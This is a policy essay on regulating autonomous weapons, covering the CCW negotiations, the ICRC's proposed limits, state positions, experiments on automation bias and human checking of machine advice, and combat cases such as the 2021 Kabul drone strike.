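The draft's first measure is a responsible chain of command. A person must assess the legal obligations, particularly as they apply to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Commanders must also give due regard to ethical considerations. The draft does not specify when the person makes the legal assessment or how many strikes it may cover, so an officer could apparently make it once for a weapon that then attacks ten times.

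The people responsible must also be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects adequately. To help them, the draft calls for preset limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It gives no figures, so a drone confined to one street for ten minutes and a drone that roams a province for a week could both count as limited.

The weapon must not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. This would stop a munition sent to attack radars from revising its target profile in flight and attacking telephone masts. But a commander who sets a broad mission, such as attacking any hostile vehicle, gives the weapon a lot of freedom even if its parameters never change.

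States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" means that a weapon nobody can recall still meets the requirement if it eventually destroys itself. The Harpy, which an operator cannot always call off, might well meet it.

A final measure would keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to "military objects". Read literally, that term would exclude weapons that target people, since a person is not an object, although the draft does not explicitly exclude them.

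The draft's prohibitions are firmer. They cover attacks on civilians, inherently indiscriminate weapons, and any use of a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Even so, how this last ban applies depends on the setting, because a weapon's effects may be predictable in a desert but not in a market.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

A later version, from July 2026, kept the measures on command, limits, mission parameters and deactivation, and also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the text as it stood or strengthen it, and asked them to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

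The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a shorter version two days later. He had removed a paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal, and Switzerland warned that further cuts could cause the whole package to fail.

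Even so, more cuts followed before the group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. Delegates described the changes at a preparatory meeting the next week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The UN produces these transcripts by machine and does not treat them as official records, so they are more reliable for the substance of a remark than for its exact words.

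| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Kept, with new wording about capability and loss of life |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept, but delegates describe it as "control and human judgment" |
| Which law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict, in the chair's summary |
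| Changes to the mission by the weapon itself | No significant change without a person | Missing, according to France |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard within the chain of command | Deleted, according to Cuba |
| Effects that the attacker cannot anticipate or limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition missing or weakened, according to Brazil |
| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain if the weapon cannot comply | Removed by the chair on 3 September |

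Brazil and Cuba also complained that the report no longer mentions reliability, predictability or traceability. Brazil said every earlier version had included them, but the December draft does not use the words.

It is less clear whether the group kept the measure on mission parameters. Hours before the adoption, according to a UN transcript, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on them. A week later, France listed limits on changes to these parameters among the missing elements. The group either dropped the measure on the last evening or left it too weak for France to count it.

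Delegations also differ on how much practical guidance remains in the report. Brazil and Peru said it still contains measures for putting control into effect, while Panama regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Italy said people may exercise the control described in the report "directly or indirectly", which seems to allow commanders to set limits and then let the machine act alone.

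The word order also matters. "Human judgement and control" suggests that people do both, while "control and human judgment", the phrase several delegations used for the final text, could allow a machine to exercise some of the control. Human Rights Watch had wanted to remove this ambiguity. It had also welcomed a broader reference to international law because that would include human rights law, which governs the police. A reference to law "applicable in armed conflict" provides less support for applying human rights law.

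Most of the changes thus moved the text closer to a restatement of existing law. Austria blamed a few delegations for making fundamental changes at the last minute. Germany's delegate said that after a few nights' rest, Germany considered the text an excellent result, given how easily the talks could have failed. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) point out that the report also places few direct obligations on the companies that develop these weapons. A commander can set only the limits that the manufacturer has built in. Horan and colleagues want states to repeat the legal review whenever someone materially modifies a weapon. France and the United States both said the group had not finished its work on that subject.

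The definition states agreed on determines which weapons the measures cover. According to Sari in EJIL: Talk!, it includes any combination of weapons and other technology that can choose and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". In den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a class of targets from which the machine chooses from a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon sent against that formation may fall outside the definition, even if it decides by itself which soldiers to hit.

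### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but considered it too weak. In August, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions. The first would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

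The ICRC's reasons for the ban are largely factual. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It warns that if anyone develops these weapons, police might also use them, and that this would probably breach the strict limits human rights law sets on force. It also warns, based on experience with other weapons, that states and armed groups may modify or misuse them, and that criminals or terrorists could do so too.

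Another reason to limit targets to objects that are military by nature is the risk of error. A tank is a military objective wherever it is, but a civilian bus is one only while it carries troops. If the troops get off before a munition arrives, the munition will hit an ordinary bus. The ICRC, citing the December text, says an earlier draft contained this limit. But the wording in that text was "military objects", which a state could argue includes a bus full of soldiers.

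Better sensors would weaken some of the reasons for the proposed ban, for example if they let a machine recognise surrender as reliably as a careful soldier. The danger of misuse would remain, because an accurate weapon is also more useful to a death squad. That is still a factual concern about how people might behave, and evidence from other weapons can help assess it. The ban nevertheless applies "in all circumstances", with no exception for a machine that proves safe.

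One justification for such a rigid rule is that governments would interpret any exception broadly. A supporter of the empirical view could accept the rule for that reason while evidence is poor and those judging the exceptions are self-interested. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on its law blog, calls for the same ban on the ground that machines should not decide who lives or dies, an argument that would still apply if the evidence improved.

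Either rule would restrict some armies more than others. The limit on objects would have little effect on an army that fights tanks and warships. An army fighting a militia that moves in pickup trucks and stores rockets in garages could hardly use autonomous weapons, because most of its targets would be military only through the militia's use of them. The ban on targeting people would also be hard to verify, since a software update could turn a drone that recognises tanks into one that recognises human shapes.

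### Four readings of one consensus

Russia, Türkiye, the United States and Austria joined the consensus of 4 September. Russia says that human control is important for complying with humanitarian law, but that each state should choose its form and methods. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions, because existing law already applies in full, and it thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm wars do.

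Türkiye put a similar position on record in more detail. It held that the report creates no legal obligations and that the word "must" in the text only restates duties a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want to accept that treaty's rules indirectly. It added that references to control do not require constant, direct control over every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may act autonomously within a mission that a person has authorised. This reasonably describes how many existing weapons work, and it also means that Türkiye would not expect to change anything because of the text.

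The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement for explaining how the two relate to each other and to compliance with the law. It wants experts to spell out how existing rules apply to these weapons and which measures help states obey them. It suggested more annual sessions, specialised subgroups and a voluntary exchange of information between governments about their practice. On this view, detailed technical work has to come before any decision on new rules.

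Austria told the preparatory meeting that people must always remain in control, and that having many national interpretations risks undermining the law. It said more discussion would not resolve the remaining issues, so states should negotiate a protocol that draws a line between what is acceptable and what is not. Singapore replied that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states that develop and use autonomous weapons stayed outside it.

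All four governments can say that control depends on the context, but they disagree about whether a government may be the only judge of its own weapons. Russia and Türkiye think it may, within existing law. The United States would add expert guidance and voluntary openness, and Austria wants rules that bind everyone.

The Review Conference in November left this question open. Halfway through the meeting, a large majority backed a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that they could not agree to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition.

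The experts will instead keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should bind states, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Since the experts also work by consensus, any state that blocked a binding text in November can do so again.

### A ship at sea and a drone in a town

Suppose the captain of a frigate on the open sea orders the crew to switch its anti-missile gun to automatic for the 40 minutes in which they expect an attack, and answers for that order. The gun fires only at fast objects closing on the ship within a few kilometres, and it has ammunition for perhaps a dozen engagements. Its software does not change, and a sailor can switch it off. This arrangement meets all the December measures. The main remaining danger is to aircraft, which the captain can reduce by checking the air traffic and raising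 the minimum speed at which an object triggers the gun. Even if it shoots only at missiles, the gun still falls under the agreed definition because it can bring down an aircraft with people on board.

Suppose an officer sends an armed drone into six streets of a town to attack men carrying rifles. The officer has studied the area and limits the drone to 30 minutes and three engagements. The drone cannot alter its instructions, and it returns to base if it loses its radio link. On paper, this mission satisfies the measures on command, limits, mission parameters and deactivation about as well as the frigate's does, and two of its limits are tighter.

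Yet the town is far more dangerous, because a shopkeeper may be guarding his door with a rifle, or a fighter may throw down his weapon as the drone approaches. What the officer knows about the streets could be out of date within a minute. To rule out the drone under the December draft, a lawyer would have to rely on its restriction to "military objects", on its ban on effects that the attacker cannot anticipate and limit, or on a judgement that this drone cannot distinguish fighters from civilians. The first argument depends on a disputed reading of two words, and the other two depend on evidence about the drone and the town.

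| Standard | Frigate's gun | Drone in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | A likely exception, with a supervisor and a veto | A person chooses each target, unless states agree otherwise |
| Crootof's floor | Acceptable if the crew can protect other aircraft | Unacceptable if nobody can take the precautions the law requires |
| Directive 3000.09 | Exempt from senior review if an operator supervises it and it selects only objects | Senior review before development and before fielding |
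| December 2025 draft | Meets all the measures | Meets most of them, with the rest in dispute |
| ICRC's additions | Allowed against missiles | Banned |

The ICRC gives the officer a definite answer, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's default gives one that is nearly as definite. Under Crootof's floor and the American directive, the officer has to go to a lawyer or a review board. The measures in the December draft mostly specify what the officer should write on the order.

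Changing the order of the mission can take the drone outside the agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. If the officer watches eight fighters enter the town and then sends the drone after them, they could count as a specific group that a person identified. The definition might then not cover the drone, even though the group could scatter into a crowd and leave the machine to pick out its members. Humanitarian law would still apply, but any extra measures for autonomous weapons might not.

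The term "context-appropriate" is useful because it directs a commander's attention to the things that ought to change the decision, such as who lives nearby and how long the weapon will run. The law already contains similar words, like "feasible" and "excessive". In many fields, courts or inspectors have made vague standards clearer by applying them case by case and publishing their reasons. No comparable process exists for autonomous weapons. The voluntary exchanges that the United States and India favour could be a start if governments described difficult cases as well as successful ones.

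Until then, the phrase mostly postpones the dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that delegations were still debating what it meant in September 2025. The organizers of a side event at the final session criticized a "Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, as listed on the website of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). States with opposite policies can all accept such a phrase, which helps explain how it survived so long in a group that needs consensus.

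States could adopt more precise rules, requiring, for example, that somebody watch the area throughout an attack, or that the weapon stop when the officer's information reaches a certain age. Tests could help set that age. If they showed that an officer's picture of a busy street stays accurate for two minutes, a limit of 30 minutes would be indefensible there, though it might be cautious on an empty sea. States would also have to decide how much risk to the shopkeeper is acceptable, which tests cannot settle. A rule that someone must keep watch protects him only if the watcher notices that he is not a fighter and stops the drone in time.

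## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

The shopkeeper depends on someone doubting the machine's conclusion about him in time. All three views of human control rely on checks like that. On the principle view, an officer who approves every strike without examining it has not really made a decision. Supporters of the empirical view need to know how many wrongful attacks a check prevents, and supporters of the scaled view count on supervisors and approvers where civilians are most at risk. Experiments in flight simulators, in online surveys and, recently, at a military academy have tested how well people catch a machine's mistakes.

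### Trusting too much and too little

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook something because the software raised no alarm.

In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues ran a well-known experiment on both errors. They put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied on their instruments alone. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) adds that 39 of 40 participants followed wrong advice from the aid, even though they could have checked it against other information that contradicted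 it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the American warship Vincennes as an example. By its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted a wrong judgement of their own. Cummings blames the display instead. It did not show how fast the aircraft was changing altitude, so the crew had to compare readings and calculate this themselves, and they concluded that a climbing airliner was descending towards them.

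Automation can also make people worse at checking over time. Cummings summarises research in which too much automation eroded people's skills and their awareness of what was going on around them. An officer who has spent months approving proposals has had little practice at identifying targets, and may struggle to identify them when the software fails. Doing more by hand keeps people alert, but it also adds to their workload, and people with too much to remember make mistakes too.

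### Four drones and one operator

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise machines, ran some of the early experiments with military tasks. In Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. They included students, trainee reserve officers and serving military personnel, all recruited for their experience with drones, piloting or the military.

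The participants used one of four displays. The simplest listed the schedule in a table, and the next showed it as a coloured timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested changes. The fourth armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this in a window of up to 30 seconds beforehand.

Cummings and Mitchell found signs of automation bias among people using this last version, which is a form of supervisory control. With the version that made suggestions, operators who could also ask for delays became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. Operators also tended to treat all probabilities alike unless the display showed uncertainty visually. When there was little to do, they coped about equally well with every version. The experiment shows that people with relevant experience can fall into these habits, but 12 participants are too few to show how often.

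Time pressure makes people use automation more. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly MIT students, to assign missiles to missions in five minutes. In one of the two sessions, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to redo the plan. Time pressure doubled the odds that they would use an automated planner (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio: 1.16 to 3.42).

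The participants' overall performance did not fall significantly under pressure. The planner may have made up for the lost time, or the pressure may have been too mild to matter. The person who did best under pressure trusted the planner, accepted its solution and then improved one pair of assignments. Others said they should have used it but had been too rushed to think clearly. Relying on a machine under pressure can therefore be sensible, but this planner never broke the basic rules of the task, so the participants had no serious mistakes to catch.

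### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment with a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It had 9,000 participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was their own side's or the enemy's.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

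People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with no background distrust AI, and that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about it.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right. Participants also did little better than chance in practice, getting an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft right when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing does no worse by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of people's willingness to follow a machine than of how well a trained analyst would check one. The survey took place in 2022, so its findings on public familiarity with AI are out of date.

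In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which anyone who looked carefully could verify the answer.

When the AI advice was wrong, the civilians had an 18.2% chance of switching to it and the cadets had an 8.3% chance, after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background and other differences. The cadets switched about twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

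The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. In about 45% of trials in both groups, participants did not switch to a correct AI recommendation, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The 1,592 civilian trials they analysed are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people who had already given the right answer. The rates of following wrong advice may also be too low, because some people's first answer already matched the wrong advice.

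These results are encouraging about future officers, but they do not prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets were far better at the task than the earlier group, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of those invited took part, for a little course credit. They were not tested under combat stresses such as two days without sleep or the recent death of a friend. The design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

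### Pairs that do worse than one of their parts

When a person checks a machine's work, the results can be better than the person's alone but worse than the machine's alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

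Combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (*g* = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was:

| Stronger alone | Combination compared with the stronger |
|---|---|
| People | Better, *g* = 0.46 |
| AI | Worse, *g* = −0.54 |

Two tasks from the same research group show the difference. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine and when to trust themselves.

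This is awkward for approval control, which most of the experiments resembled. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If weapons follow the same pattern, a human check will help most where soldiers are better than the machine and least where the machine is better, which is where armies have the most reason to use it.

Those experiments used older AI systems, but experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse the newer experiments, and the agents drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself.

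Neither analysis can show how well a human check would work in combat. The experiments covered many civilian tasks, and their results varied widely. They also measured average performance, but an army might reasonably accept a slightly lower average if the person prevented the worst mistakes. Judging whether people do this requires looking at the cases in which the machine was wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did so with 416 online raters and 3,957 questions. Many of the questions asked people to judge the behaviour of AI systems, such as whether a planned action was safe. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer from three raters. Without help, these groups were right 62.5% of the time, close to one leading AI model's 65.3%, but the groups and the model often got different questions wrong.

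On the questions this model got wrong, the unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time. When raters saw three answers suggested by the same model, with reasons, the figure dropped to 20.6%. Their accuracy on the questions the model got right rose by 7.3 percentage points, so their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. The overall figure alone would not show that the raters had become much worse at catching the model's errors.

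Groups that saw the suggested answers also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans, 81.2% compared with 89.7% for unaided groups. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the drop. Their raters were paid online workers answering questions at a desk, but judging a machine's proposal is close to what an approving officer does.

There may also be few mistakes that people can catch. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Simply combining their judgements improved accuracy over the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points, because a combined system also has to pick the right answer when the two disagree.

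### How much of the decision is the person's?

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate how much a person contributes to what a person and a machine do together. It measures causal responsibility, meaning the person's actual influence on the outcome, rather than blame or legal liability.

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain something is. Let *Y* be the machine's classification of an object as a target or a non-target, and let *Z* be whether the weapon attacks it. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about whether an attack will happen, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's classification. The person's share is:

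Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

If an officer approves every strike the machine proposes and never orders any others, anyone who knows the machine's classifications can predict every attack with certainty, so the officer's share is zero. The officer may still have full authority to refuse and bear full legal responsibility. The share is 1 if the machine's classification doesn't help predict what the officer will do.

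Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final decision to a person. Its inputs are how common targets are, how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other objects, and how each values correct and mistaken attacks. Douer and Meyer assume an ideal officer, who knows how good the machine is, has separate evidence about each object and makes the best use of both.

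In the main example, one object in five is a target. The officer's share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good at telling targets apart, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. Even a perfectly rational officer would defer to a much better machine, so the drop doesn't depend on laziness. The officer has more influence when their priorities differ from the designers'. Even with a machine three times as good, the share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if the officer's threshold for attacking is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's.

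Douer and Meyer conclude that demanding a human in the loop without asking what the person contributes can be misleading and futile. This is a strong objection to treating an approval button as proof of human control. But the measure cannot distinguish careful agreement from carelessness. An officer who studied every proposal for an hour and found them all correct would score zero, the same as one who approved them all without reading them. On the principle view, the careful officer has made each decision, and the low score would be no reason to remove that officer.

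The model also leaves out time, so it does not capture the main difference between approval control and supervisory control, which is what happens if the officer does not decide.

### One hundred proposals

In an invented example, software proposes 100 attacks, 10 of which are wrong, and a weak reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong proposals and 5% of the right ones. This stops three wrongful attacks and, on average, 4.5 lawful ones. Seven of the remaining 92.5 attacks are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 7.6%.

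In general, let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Case | Wrong proposals per 100 | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Wrongful attacks left | Error rate after review | Lawful attacks lost per wrongful one stopped |
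|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 | 30% | 5% | 7 | 7.6% | 1.5 |
| Better reviewer | 10 | 80% | 5% | 2 | 2.3% | 0.6 |
| Suspicious reviewer | 10 | 60% | 40% | 4 | 6.9% | 6 |
| Reviewer who rejects at random | 10 | 30% | 30% | 7 | 10% | 9 |
| Worse software | 40 | 30% | 5% | 28 | 32.9% | 0.25 |
| Better software | 1 | 30% | 5% | 0.7 | 0.7% | 16.5 |

The suspicious reviewer stops twice as many wrongful attacks as the original one, but also blocks 36 lawful attacks. Rejecting proposals at random stops wrongful and lawful attacks in the same proportion, so the error rate doesn't change. With the worse software, review blocks few lawful attacks for each wrongful one it stops, but almost a third of the attacks that go ahead are still wrongful. An army using this software should fix or withdraw it instead of relying on the reviewer.

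Review is worth its cost if the harm it prevents is greater than the value of the lawful attacks it blocks plus the cost of the reviewer's time. If *W* is the harm of a wrongful attack, *L* the value of a lawful one and *K* the cost of reviewing one proposal, the condition is:

*e* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L* + *K*

If the reviewer's time matters little, review is worthwhile in the original case when a wrongful attack is at least 1.5 times as bad as losing a lawful one. Most people would accept that if the wrongful attack might kill a family and the army could try the lawful one again the next day. With the better software, a wrongful attack must be at least 16.5 times as bad. That could still be right for bombing apartment buildings, but hardly for defending a ship against missiles, where a single blocked shot might sink the ship.

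Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of mistakes when the software is very good. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If the reviewer of the better software caught only 10% of its errors, they would block about 50 lawful attacks for each wrongful one they stopped.

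Suppose that, in the original case, the 100 proposals came from 1,000 objects that the software examined, and nobody attacked the other 900. The reviewer's share under the ResQu measure is then about 9%. A reviewer who rejected the same number of proposals at random would get the same share, because the formula measures how much a person changes the outcome, regardless of whether the changes are good. Anyone judging a reviewer therefore also needs to know how many wrong and how many right proposals the reviewer rejects.

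### What makes a check better

**Independent information** has the best support. Raters in Shi and colleagues' experiment corrected more of the model's errors when they had not seen its suggestions. An army could have analysts record what they see before the software's label appears. It could also give them a source the software did not use, such as a second camera. In Douer and Meyer's model, people influence the outcome significantly only if they add something the machine lacks.

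A second AI model is a less independent checker than a person. Shi and colleagues found that two leading models tended to fail on the same questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Another option is to divide the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. In an attack, the software might look for vehicles while an officer finds out who lives nearby.

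**Enough time** is plainly necessary, and van Diggelen and colleagues treat it as a condition of meaningful control. But the experiments reveal little about how much is enough. Horowitz and Kahn shortened the time limit and hid more of the aircraft in the same rounds, so they could not separate the two effects. Cummings and Mitchell's operators had up to 30 seconds to use their veto and still showed signs of automation bias. Patriot crews in Iraq had ten seconds. Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to check the proposal against.

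The evidence that **training** helps is mixed. The West Point results are promising, but Cummings cites studies with conflicting results on whether training reduces automation bias. A short course might even make things worse if it gives people only moderate knowledge, which was associated with the most switching in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits. It also warns that badly designed interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

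Making people answer for their decisions may also help. Cummings describes a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants who had to justify their performance in a flight simulator made fewer errors of both commission and omission. Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, since people tend to make less effort in groups. This is a problem for armies that add a second or third signature to make a strike safer. They might do better to have each reviewer reach a conclusion before seeing the others'.

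**Seeded errors** are mistakes that an army could deliberately put in the queue to see whether reviewers notice them, such as an old image of a bus labelled as a troop carrier. None of the experiments above tested this method. Lyell and Coiera's finding gives it some indirect support, because reviewers who regularly met mistakes would have less reason to assume that the software was always right. Seeding would also measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which an army cannot learn from real attacks if nobody discovers the mistakes. The army would have to make it impossible to fire at a seeded target. The seeded errors would also have to be as subtle as the software's real ones, since a reviewer who spots a mislabelled bus may still approve an attack on the shopkeeper.

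## What wars have shown about human, machine and mixed control

The people in these experiments sat at desks, and nobody died when they approved a mistake. Evidence from combat comes mostly from attacks that went badly enough to prompt an investigation. In some of these attacks people did everything themselves, and in others they relied on a machine to identify or propose the target.

### A crew with eight hours to look

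In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, on 29 August 2021, a US team was looking for a second attacker. People carried out every step of the operation, and machines supplied only video and a guided missile. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the team, a "strike cell" in Qatar, picked out an aid worker called Zemari Ahmadi and followed his car around the city. After eight hours of surveillance, a drone fired on the car at his home.

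The missile killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. The youngest child was two, according to CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in conflict. The Pentagon first announced that it had stopped a bomber. It admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times reconstructed Ahmadi's day and suggested that the suspicious containers in his car held water.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated the Kabul drone strike and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to fit new information to what one already believes. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed the child then, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe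 found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. He acknowledged that he had weeks to study data that the team had to judge in hours, as quoted in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

The case supports the empirical view's claim that people make lethal mistakes even with a good camera and most of a day to watch. It gives less support to the idea that a machine should have chosen the target. The team had been told to look for a white Toyota, and a program with the same description and the same expectations about a bomber's movements could have followed the same man. Software that only searches the video for people near the target and warns the crew might have helped. But a better observer or machine can do little about weak evidence, and The Intercept (2021) concluded more generally that the evidence behind such strikes is often "razor thin".

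The Kabul strike is also a problem for the argument that human control leaves somebody to answer for a wrongful death. People controlled the attack from start to finish, and it killed ten people. The Pentagon's investigator, Said, found no crime and no individual negligence, only an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). With blame spread among so many, the Pentagon decided in December 2021 to punish nobody, though defenders of the responsibility argument can say that it could have decided otherwise.

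### Operators who meant to hit civilians

The strike cell in Qatar was trying to hit a bomber, but Russian drone operators near Kherson, in southern Ukraine, used just as much control over their weapons to hunt civilians. They fly small drones across the Dnipro River, steer them by live video, and either drop explosives on the target or crash the drone into it.

The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which works for the UN Human Rights Council, found that these attacks began in July 2024. They struck Kherson city and 16 other localities along more than 100 kilometres of the river (UN Geneva, 2025). By May 2025 they had killed roughly 150 civilians (JURIST, *UN investigators*). The commission based its findings on 91 interviews, with local officials as well as victims and witnesses, and also examined over 300 videos and more than 600 posts on Telegram (The Kyiv Independent).

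The UN commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity. It inferred a plan from the regularity of the attacks, which followed "the same modus operandi", according to the UN press release reproduced in *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces’ drone attacks against civilians* (Ukraine Crisis Media Center, 2025). In October 2025 it extended its findings to an area of more than 300 kilometres across three regions. It added the crime of forcible transfer because it found that the attacks were meant to drive people from their homes (UN News, 2025). Russia denies that it targets civilians.

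The Kherson attacks show that a human operator gives civilians little protection when that operator, or the army giving the orders, wants them dead. These operators could see whom they were about to kill, so they had the knowledge that the argument from dignity requires. The attacks do not refute the principle view, because nobody who defends human control thinks it is enough to make an attack lawful.

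Arkin hoped that machines would behave better because they feel no hatred or fear. That would help prevent abuses by soldiers who lose control, but the commission described a coordinated state policy. An autonomous drone programmed to attack anything that moves on a riverside road would carry out such a policy without tiring. Some human operators might refuse, or later testify against their commanders. The case therefore gives some support to the ICRC's worry about misuse and to a ban on machines that target people, even very accurate ones.

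### The airliner and the warship

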